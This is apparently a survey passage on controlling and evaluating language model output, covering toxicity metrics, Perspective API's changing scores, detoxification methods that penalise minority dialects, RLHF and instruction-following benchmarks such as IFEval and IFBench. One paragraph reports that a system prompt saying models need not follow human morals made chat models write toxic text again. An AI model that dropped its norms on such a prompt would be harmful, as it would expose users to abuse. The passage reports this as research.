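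The maximum can be much higher than the average. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is (24 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 25, or 0.13, but the maximum is 0.9. Toxicity probability is also sensitive to rare failures. If each continuation has a 3 percent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53 percent, so the model would fail on more than half of the prompts. This strictness makes sense for a product with many users, since a single abusive text can do harm.

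On nontoxic prompts, a small GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger but did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50.

Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Training it further on text labeled toxic or nontoxic, as in CTRL, lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.44. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered it to 0.43. Further training on about 150,000 nontoxic web documents, without labels, lowered it to 0.23. PPLM lowered it the most, to 0.17.

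PPLM's result, however, is not comparable with the others. The method was so slow that Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and maximum toxicity tends to rise with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.48 with 25 continuations would correspond to 0.23 with 10, so the smaller sample could account for much of PPLM's apparent gain. The real effect of sample size is smaller than this because prompts differ in risk.

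### DExperts and GeDi

Liu and colleagues tested *DExperts* on 10,000 of the nontoxic prompts. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of these, but generated the full 25 continuations for each. The base model was the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. The comments came from a public competition organised by Jigsaw.

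| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Nontoxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 trained further on nontoxic web pages | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

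PPLM had almost no effect here. The sample size may not be the only reason, because Liu and colleagues also used a larger GPT-2 and had to train a new classifier for it. DExperts had the lowest toxicity, with only slightly higher perplexity than the further-trained GPT-2. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, the toxicity probability for DExperts would mean that about 0.5 percent of its continuations were toxic, compared with 2.9 percent for GPT-2.

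Steering away from toxic text with the anti-expert alone worked fairly well, although the same approach had failed to make negative prompts positive. This is probably because avoiding toxic language is enough to make text nontoxic, while text that avoids negative language may be neutral rather than positive. DExperts also needed few toxic examples. It matched GeDi's level of toxicity with experts trained for three minutes on about 650 comments. It also lowered the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111.

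Liu and colleagues collected human comparisons of 960 pairs of continuations from 120 prompts, with three raters per pair. Against each rival, the raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged it more toxic. The margin over plain GPT-2 was 10 percent, and the raters found the two equally fluent despite the difference in perplexity. The margin is much smaller than one might expect from the automatic scores, mainly because the raters saw single random continuations instead of the worst of 25, and most pairs of random continuations contain no toxic text.

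Human judges also rated GeDi better than one would expect from its perplexity of 60. Krause and colleagues had tested it on openings of online comments that were hard for a classifier to label. On a scale from 1 (nontoxic) to 3 (toxic), the judges gave GPT-2 an average of 1.45 and two versions of GeDi 1.17 and 1.13. They rated GeDi's linguistic quality no lower than GPT-2's. The test included only 100 texts per model. Krause and colleagues always picked the most likely token, while Liu and colleagues sampled at random, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement about fluency.

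The experts in DExperts and the scoring classifier may share some errors. The experts learned from human labels in a Jigsaw competition dataset, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that toxicity labels in this field usually follow the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. The paper also lists DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's own scores, which is inaccurate, because Liu and colleagues used Perspective only to select web pages for the further-trained GPT-2.

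### False alarms after detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined what low scores mean. They worked at DeepMind, and their co-authors included Dathathri, the first author of PPLM. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data.
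- They generated up to four drafts per prompt and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the best of the four if none qualified.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

On nontoxic prompts, the unmodified model had a toxicity probability of 0.44. The strictest training filter lowered it to 0.17, choosing among drafts lowered it to 0.05, and using both lowered it to 0.01.

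Welbl and colleagues then had people judge 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three annotators per text. They oversampled texts with high Perspective scores, because these were rare, and weighted the results to correct for this. On average, human and automatic scores fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people found most of the texts that Perspective still rated above 0.75 to be harmless.

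A classifier's false alarms matter more as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless ones. If 300 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 270 of them and about 19 harmless ones, so 93 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. If a less toxic model writes only 10 toxic texts in 10,000, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 31 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. The problem is worse for toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 texts is flagged. With the same error rate, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still score about 5 percent. Once a method's score is near that level, a further reduction may only mean that it avoids harmless text that the classifier would wrongly flag.

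The false alarms also followed patterns. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Other errors came from the 20-token limit, which can cut off a word so that the remaining part looks rude. Welbl and colleagues found that automatic and human scores agreed better on longer texts, and they recommend using longer samples and removing the incomplete last sentence.

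### Worse text by and about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied what else these methods suppress. They applied PPLM, GeDi, filtering and further training on nontoxic text to a medium-sized GPT-2, then measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets. Some tweets were in African American English, and others had the same meaning in what Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

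All the methods that change the model's probabilities made the harmless tweets less predictable, but unevenly. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger GeDi control widened the gap between dialects. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English, and the strongest GeDi setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

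Perplexity on existing tweets penalizes GeDi harshly for each token it suppresses, even when another wording would have served as well. At GeDi's recommended strength, the perplexities were nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues had to use a much weaker setting for their main comparison. Because of this limitation, they also had crowd workers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of plain GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style for African American English prompts than for White-Aligned English ones. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with African American English prompts as with White-Aligned English prompts.

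Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups occur unusually often in toxic text. A steering model learns to associate both the dialect and the group names with toxicity. If a word is three times as likely under a toxic anti-expert as under a nontoxic expert, the DExperts formula divides its relative probability by 3 at α = 1 and by 9 at α = 2, the strength Liu and colleagues used. It does this whether or not the sentence is abusive. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but its experts learned from the same competition data, so it probably has the same problem.

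Welbl and colleagues found similar damage when they filtered the training data instead, which supports this explanation. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made the models worse at predicting text about the women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The strictest filter also made the model worse overall, so that it predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters.

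The scoring classifier can also exaggerate differences between groups. When Welbl and colleagues prompted this filtered model with tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found no clear difference.

### A classifier that changed over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the original prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number scored as toxic had fallen 46 percent, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to nontoxic, and 232 had changed from nontoxic to toxic.

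Many of the changes were corrections. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But researchers who still used the published prompt scores kept the old errors, and those who copied results from earlier papers mixed scores from two versions of the classifier.

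UDDIA, a decoding-time method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, slightly worse than the 0.314 that Liu and colleagues had reported for DExperts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA texts a few months later with a newer version of the toxicity scorer, the result was 0.236. Comparing that score with the old one for DExperts would wrongly suggest that UDDIA was clearly better, because the DExperts texts would also score lower under the newer version.

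The problem also affected HELM, a benchmark that added new models over time and kept the scores of earlier ones. After rescoring, the share of texts rated toxic changed for 13 of its 37 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, provided the researchers scored all the texts at about the same time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts behind the UDDIA comparison, most of the older methods kept their relative positions, but UDDIA looked worse relative to the others and further training on nontoxic text looked better. Changes in the classifier are therefore unlikely to overturn the main results in the DExperts table, though the table's exact numbers are comparable only with scores from the same period.

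### Reasons for automatic scoring

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that toxicity classifiers are inaccurate but argued that systematic comparisons need them because they can score text at a large scale. Their test generated 250,000 continuations for most methods, while their human study covered 960 pairs. Large samples are especially important when failures are rare. If 0.5 percent of a model's texts are toxic, someone who reads 1,000 will find about five, which is too few to tell two good methods apart.

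Human judgment of toxicity also varies. Annotators in the study by Welbl and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Reading toxic text can also distress annotators, and Welbl and colleagues let theirs opt out. A given version of a classifier applies the same criteria to every text, and the study's results suggest that it can rank methods correctly on average even when it misjudges many individual texts. This argument for using classifiers is strongest when scores differ widely, as with GPT-2's 0.520 and DExperts' 0.128, and weak when both methods score close to zero.

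Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers who use automatic scoring publish their generated texts, state when they scored them, and rescore the texts of earlier methods before making comparisons. For a benchmark like HELM, they suggested rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added, to detect changes in the classifier.

### Scoring chat models in 2025 and 2026

Perspective remained in use for newer models. *SGM* (2025), for example, used it to score the output of models that process both images and text. But Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to score new texts with it or rescore old ones. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that later classifiers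 can be compared with it.

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. *QuEst* (2025) gave eight language models, including chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, 20,000 prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. A larger Llama model was then given each prompt and response, with a question such as whether the response was safe or unsafe. The toxicity score came from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) had its judge rate responses from 1 to 5, where 3 includes a dismissive tone or subtle bias and 5 includes hate speech. Such a scale is meant to measure severity, which Perspective's probability does not. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used a language model rather than Perspective for this reason.

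A judge that sees the user's message can also score a reply in context, while Perspective scored each continuation by itself. *TriEval* (2026) gives reproducibility as another reason for using a judge model, since Perspective could change between versions. But a judge's scores are reproducible only if researchers keep the judge fixed. A company can replace the model behind an online service without notice, and a small change in the judge's instructions can alter the scores. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend judges with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and ask researchers to publish the settings and instructions they used.

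AI companies test for a wider range of harm than rude language, and they prompt models with requests rather than half-sentences. OpenAI uses an automatic grader to check whether models respond safely to requests for disallowed content, including a second set of harder requests. It also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would never write anything unsafe. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI drew difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke unsafe responses. It reports that the model was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests.

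## Instruction tuning and the tests it brought (2019 to 2026)

Testing a model with requests only makes sense if the model treats its input as instructions. In 2019, models still treated the input as text to continue, and a control code, classifier or word list specified the desired attribute. OpenAI's work on learning from human judgments changed this, although it began with positive sentiment, one of the field's standard attributes.

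### Human preferences for a single attribute

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it further on books. They then gave it book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write 24 more. Paid annotators saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one. From 5,000 such choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a network whose score r is higher for continuations that people would pick. They used this score to tune GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For a continuation y of an excerpt x, the full reward was

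R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. The second term penalises drifting away from ρ. Averaged over π's outputs, it is β times the KL divergence, which PPLM also used to protect fluency.

The model that earns the highest possible average reward is

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If r is the logarithm of an attribute classifier's probability, this is Bayes' rule with the classifier's factor raised to the power 1/β. The goal is therefore the same as in the decoding-time methods, but training stores the result in the weights, so generation takes no extra computation. Another difference is that the score comes from people's choices instead of labelled reviews.

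This made a difference even for sentiment. On 1,024 new excerpts, annotators preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88 percent of the time. They preferred it 77 percent of the time to a GPT-2 that the researchers had tuned in the same way to satisfy a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 gave about the same results. The evaluation somewhat favours the tuned model, because the annotators came from the company that had supplied the training choices. Not everyone shared their taste, either. They picked the same continuation as the researchers only 38 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent.

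The tuned model wrote happy text after any excerpt and could not switch to another attribute. When an excerpt had three people approaching a constable's counter, for example, the model wrote that he "smiled as he saw them". To get "vividly descriptive" text instead, Ziegler and colleagues had to collect new choices and train another model.

### An attribute described in words

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, replaced the label with a description, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". To check first whether base models could use such descriptions, they followed each generated text with a question asking whether it contained the attribute, and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Across six attributes, including threats and swearing, the largest GPT-2's answers matched Perspective's labels 72.7 percent of the time,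 and those of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, matched 87.3 percent. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

To steer with a description, the program runs the model twice for each token. One run sees only the prompt x. The other sees "The following text contains", then the description and the prompt, which makes toxic words *more* likely. For each word w, the program calculates

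Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | description, x)

If Δ(w) is negative, the method multiplies the word's probability after the plain prompt by exp(λ · Δ(w)), where λ sets the strength, and then rescales all the probabilities. For example, if an insult has a probability of 0.3 after the plain prompt and 0.5 after the description, Δ(w) is −0.2. With λ = 10, the factor is e⁻², or about 0.135, and the insult's probability drops to about 0.04 before rescaling. The method resembles DExperts but needs no training, because its anti-expert is the same model with a different prompt.

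Schick and colleagues asked for toxic text in order to avoid it because, they explain, language models of the time handled negation badly. Even a person who reads "The following text is not racist:" expects a text that someone might take for racist, not a remark about the weather. The same wording may lead a base model toward such text, so asking GPT-2 for harmless text in this way could make toxic output more likely.

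On 1,225 prompts that lead many models to write toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1 to 29.5 percent at the strongest setting, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Human raters who judged continuations of 100 of these prompts found fewer toxic ones than Perspective did, but the share still fell by about half, from 39.0 to 19.7 percent. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent. Full descriptions worked better than single keywords such as "rude" and "hateful". The descriptions left 34.7 percent of the texts toxic, while the keywords left 36.9 percent at twice the strength.

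### The request as the input

InstructGPT extended Ziegler's method from book excerpts to requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 with rankings of four to nine outputs, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reward again combined a learned score r(x, y) with a penalty for drifting from an earlier model, but x was now a request, such as one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Because the reward model takes the request as input, a single model can learn to score friendliness in one answer and brevity in another.

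The evaluation changed along with the input. Annotators compared whole answers to customers' requests, and 85 percent of the time they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer to GPT-3's. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Annotators also noted whether an answer attempted the right task and met explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit.

Tuning on instructions alone did not produce this result. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to these versions almost four times out of five. One likely reason is that public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming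 made up about 57 percent.

### Toxicity with and without a request

Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity on 5,000 of Gehman's prompts, spread evenly across levels of toxicity. They ran each prompt without an instruction, with an instruction to complete the sentence "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and with one to do so "using maximally biased and offensive language". The table averages the Perspective scores of one continuation per prompt, so the numbers are not comparable with the worst-of-25 scores for DExperts.

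| Model (175 billion parameters) | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 trained on example answers only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When it was asked to be respectful, its average toxicity score was 16 percent below GPT-3's, and Ouyang and colleagues reported about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs. Human ratings on 1,729 prompts showed the same pattern in these two conditions. When asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

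The gap between the respectful and the offensive condition was 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT. This was a large improvement by the standards of controllable text generation, because the user could now move the attribute in either direction with a sentence, but it was less welcome in a product. The researchers had told annotators producing the training data to put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests, and had left training the model to refuse for later.

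Even without special steering, later GPT models were much less likely to produce toxic text. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports a toxicity probability as low as about 1 percent on nontoxic prompts, compared with 50 percent for GPT-3 in Gehman's original test. But a system prompt, the text that sets a chat model's general behaviour, could make the models produce toxic text again by stating that they did not need to align with human morals.

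### One label or several checks

Suppose a test gives a model the opening "The lake" and the target "positive sentiment". A sentence about the lake's beauty in spring passes, and so does a glowing review of a hotel on its shore, because the test checks only sentiment. The score is the share of continuations labeled positive.

Suppose a shop asks a chat model to "write a polite two-sentence refusal that quotes the customer's complaint." The customer has asked for a refund and written, "This kettle is useless and your service is a disgrace." A suitable answer would be, "We are sorry to read that 'this kettle is useless and your service is a disgrace'. We cannot refund it after 30 days, but we would be glad to repair it."

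This answer has to pass several checks at once:

- It refuses the refund.
- It is polite.
- It has two sentences.
- It repeats the complaint accurately.
- What it states about the 30-day limit is true.

A program can search for the quoted words and count the sentences, although a full stop inside the quotation could make the count wrong. Judging politeness requires a person or a judge model, and checking the time limit requires the shop's terms. A sentiment classifier would probably label the answer negative because it contains "useless", "disgrace" and "cannot", even though the harshest words are the customer's. It would label "Thank you for your lovely message!" positive, although that reply fails almost every check.

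The scores also follow a different logic. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to request i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. One can average these values over all constraints, which gives a rate similar to attribute accuracy. Or one can count only the answers that meet every constraint:

success rate = (1/m) Σᵢ ( sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₙ )

where m is the number of requests and n the number of constraints in request i. A single zero makes the whole product zero. If a model meets each of five constraints 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of its answers. If the failures always fell on the same answers, the figure would be 90 percent, and if they never did, it would be 50 percent.

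An average rate is useful to someone who can generate many texts and discard the bad ones, but a shop that sends a customer a single reply needs that reply to be right.

### Constraints that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that has to appear three times, a ban on commas, or an exact closing phrase. This avoids judgments that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a text is funny or explains enough without explaining too much.

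To build the 541 prompts, they attached one to three of these instructions to a basic task, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand. In *UltraGen*, Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) count an average of 1.54 constraints per prompt.

IFEval reports accuracy per instruction and per prompt, and a prompt counts as correct only if the response follows all of its instructions. Each score has a strict and a loose version. If a prompt asks for the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts part of it in bold, a plain text search won't find the phrase. For the loose score, the program also checks the response with its formatting marks, first line, or last line removed, and with every combination of these changes. The response passes if any version does. A response can then pass despite an added introduction like "Sure,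 here it is:", but so can one that exceeded a word limit, because removing a line shortens it.

| Model (2023) | Per instruction, strict | Per prompt, strict | Per instruction, loose | Per prompt, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.57% | 76.89% | 85.37% | 79.30% |
| PaLM 2 S | 55.76% | 43.07% | 59.11% | 46.95% |

The strict scores fit the multiplication rule well. With 1.54 independent constraints per prompt, GPT-4's per-instruction score of 83.57 percent would give a per-prompt score of about 76 percent, almost exactly the measured value. The two scores are close only because the prompts have so few constraints.

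IFEval is objective because it checks only verifiable constraints, such as length, and ignores the rest of the task. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. An answer that names the wrong person passes if it is short enough. The benchmark also does not test control of sentiment or topic, the two attributes that researchers had studied most.

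### The old attributes as instructions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) returned to these attributes in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*. They argue that the older tests don't transfer directly, because those tests supply the attribute as a fixed label and the input as an unfinished text. Rewriting each label as one standard sentence would not be enough, since a model might follow that sentence but fail on another wording.

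Their benchmark, CoDI-Eval, covers sentiment, topic, length, keywords and toxicity avoidance. For most tasks, they wrote 20 instructions by hand, had GPT-3.5 expand them to 100, and then had it rewrite these repeatedly in different styles until they had 1,000. One of the resulting instructions is "Produce some text that expresses great happiness." The benchmark includes nine sentiments, including fear and surprise, and 18 topics. Classifiers score sentiment and topic, and a program checks length and keywords. For toxicity, a prompt counts as a success only if none of 20 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective.

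| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Sentiment and topic together | Length | Toxicity avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.0% | 95.1% | 76.1% | 55.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 85.9% | 91.4% | 68.6% | 46.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, base version | 63.5% | 70.1% | 38.7% | 22.2% | 5.9% |

GPT-4 met the sentiment and topic targets together 70 percent of the time, compared with the 86 percent expected if success on each were independent. Some pairs may be awkward to combine, but part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because both classifiers have to recognise their target. When Chen and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-3.5's responses per task by hand, people agreed with the automatic result 94.5 percent of the time for sentiment, 98.5 percent for topic and 89.5 percent for the combination.

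The base version of Llama 2 did far worse than the chat version when both were given only an instruction, as expected. Five worked examples did not help the base version, whose average across all tasks stayed at about 42 percent. Chen and colleagues think this was because the examples had too little in common with the instruction that followed.

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 met a minimum word count 98 percent of the time but an exact word count only 6 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that models have no explicit mechanism for counting and produce tokens, which do not correspond one to one with words. Earlier research had mostly measured attributes that a text can have to a degree, whereas an exact length is either met or missed.

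### Unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's types of constraint. They wrote 58 new types, such as using two statements for every question, and attached them to 300 requests from real users that had not appeared in any public data. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent on the resulting benchmark, IFBench.

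Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap as evidence of overfitting, with models learning the familiar constraints instead of a general skill. The comparison doesn't prove this, because they also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20.

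They then used the checking programs as a reward for reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 improved from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench, even though none of the IFBench constraints were in its training data. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

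The reward measures only what the program checks, and some constraints conflict with the task. For example, it is hard to write a tiramisu recipe without using any word twice. Most models prioritized the recipe, while the newly trained ones tended to prioritize the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a second term to the objective that rewards the general quality of the answer, similar to PPLM's safeguards for fluency.

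### Dozens of constraints at once

Yun, Peng and Shang's *UltraGen* tests models on requests with far more constraints, as a detailed travel plan might have. It builds each list of constraints from an existing web text. GPT-4o describes the text's style and content, and a program extracts properties such as its length and some of its words. The model under test must then write a text that meets every constraint on the list. The constraints can't contradict each other because they all describe one real text. The lists from web pages have 45.9 constraints on average, of which a program can check 38.1. A later version, *ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025), has about 70 per text.

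*UltraGen* scores the average share of constraints that a text meets, not the share of texts that meet them all. With 70 independent constraints, a model that met each one 99 percent of the time would meet all of them in 49 percent of its texts. A model that met each one 90 percent of the time would do so in fewer than one text in a thousand, and almost every model would score zero on the stricter measure.

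Even the average share of constraints met fell as the lists grew. Given 50 constraints, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters met 37.4 percent of them. Training it to reconstruct texts from such lists, and then to prefer its more successful attempts, raised this to 44.8 percent. Yun and colleagues also found that two somewhat larger models met a constraint less often when it came late in the list. They suggest that training data rarely includes requests with more than 30 precise constraints.

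### Where the scores stand in 2026

IFEval can now barely distinguish between good models. In June 2026, the score-listing site LLM Stats listed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model at 95.0 percent, far above GPT-4's 2023 results on all four of IFEval's scores. This pattern is common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests that were meant to stay difficult for years but lasted only months.

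IFBench is still used, including by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. But the results below 50 percent are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now, because they date from mid-2025 and several generations of models have appeared since. The 3-billion-parameter model in *UltraGen* is an even poorer guide.

Most of these tests are also in English. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, adds constraints written for Chinese. Translating IFEval's rules would not be enough, because some of them, such as using only lowercase letters, have no meaning in Chinese characters.

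## Older methods compared with prompted chat models (2023 to 2026)

The instruction benchmarks measure how well a prompted model follows requests, but they don't test whether an older control method would do better on the same task. In 2023, researchers began comparing older methods with prompted models directly, with opposite results. Ashok and Póczos concluded that prompting was better on most tasks, while Lorandi and Belz concluded that specialised systems beat prompted chat models.

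### ChatGPT and small specialised models

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT and several open models of about 7 billion parameters with smaller models built for each task. For topic, sentiment and keywords, the smaller models were GPT-2 and T5, both fine-tuned for the task, and Diffusion-LM, which turns random noise into text over many steps while a classifier steers it. For the sentiment task, models had to write an Amazon review with a given star rating, a control much like CTRL's rating codes. A GPT-3.5 model judged topic and sentiment, and a program measured how many keywords appeared.

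| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on the task | 63.4% | 76.5% | 88.9% |
| T5, trained on the task | 67.3% | 83.9% | 94.8% |
| Diffusion-LM | 68.9% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| LLaMA 7B, request only | 45.3% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, with examples | 63.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| ChatGPT, request only | 66.4% | 84.5% | 97.3% |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 98.1% |

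When prompted without examples, ChatGPT scored about the same as Diffusion-LM on topic and sentiment control. With five examples per class, it scored clearly higher than Diffusion-LM, and its topic score rose by 22 points. Part of this gain may come from the judge, a model from the same family as ChatGPT that had also been given five examples per category. The examples may have led ChatGPT to write text that fit the judge's criteria for each topic.

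Examples raised the sentiment score of LLaMA 7B, a base model, by 27 points. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, scored 78.4 percent without examples and 86.9 percent with them. So instruction tuning made a large difference when the prompt contained only a request, and very little when it also contained examples.

ChatGPT did worse when it had to produce an exact number of words. Sun and colleagues gave it the start of a sentence from a romance novel or a short story and asked it to add a set number of words, from 2 to 10, ending on a specified word. A GPT-2 model they had trained on this task got the count right 64 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for ChatGPT and 17 percent for Alpaca. ChatGPT's wrong answers were too short, and its success rate fell from about 60 percent at five words to about 40 percent at six. Worked examples lowered its overall success rate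 to 37 percent, apparently because it imitated their length.

ChatGPT also did worse than a model with 140 million parameters at paraphrasing a sentence to match the grammatical structure of another. On one of the two data sets, the small model scored 47.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, and ChatGPT scored 10.5.

Sun and colleagues conclude that large models can handle broad attributes such as sentiment but struggle with precise constraints. However, the small models were each trained for a single task. The results show that a small model can learn to count words, but someone with a new constraint would first have to train a small model for it.

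### Asking and steering the same model

Ashok and Póczos tested prompting and steering on the same model, Mistral 7B Instruct. The steering methods included FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding. NeuroLogic A\*esque, a 2022 method, drafts the most likely continuation after each candidate token and has a classifier score the draft, while FUDGE predicts how the text will end without drafting it.

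To get labelled text for the classifiers, Ashok and Póczos had the model write three continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts and had GPT-3.5 label them. This trained the classifiers on the kind of text they would steer, which the original versions of these methods often did not do.

Each method generated one text for each of 50 prompts, or 20 prompts for the topic task. Three crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. The table gives the average attribute ratings.

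| Method | Nontoxic | Positive | World news | Sensationalist | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (first author) | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Request only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| DExperts | 7.22* | 7.39* | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
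| No control | 6.48* | 7.26* | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |

\* Base version of Mistral. All other model scores are for Mistral Instruct.

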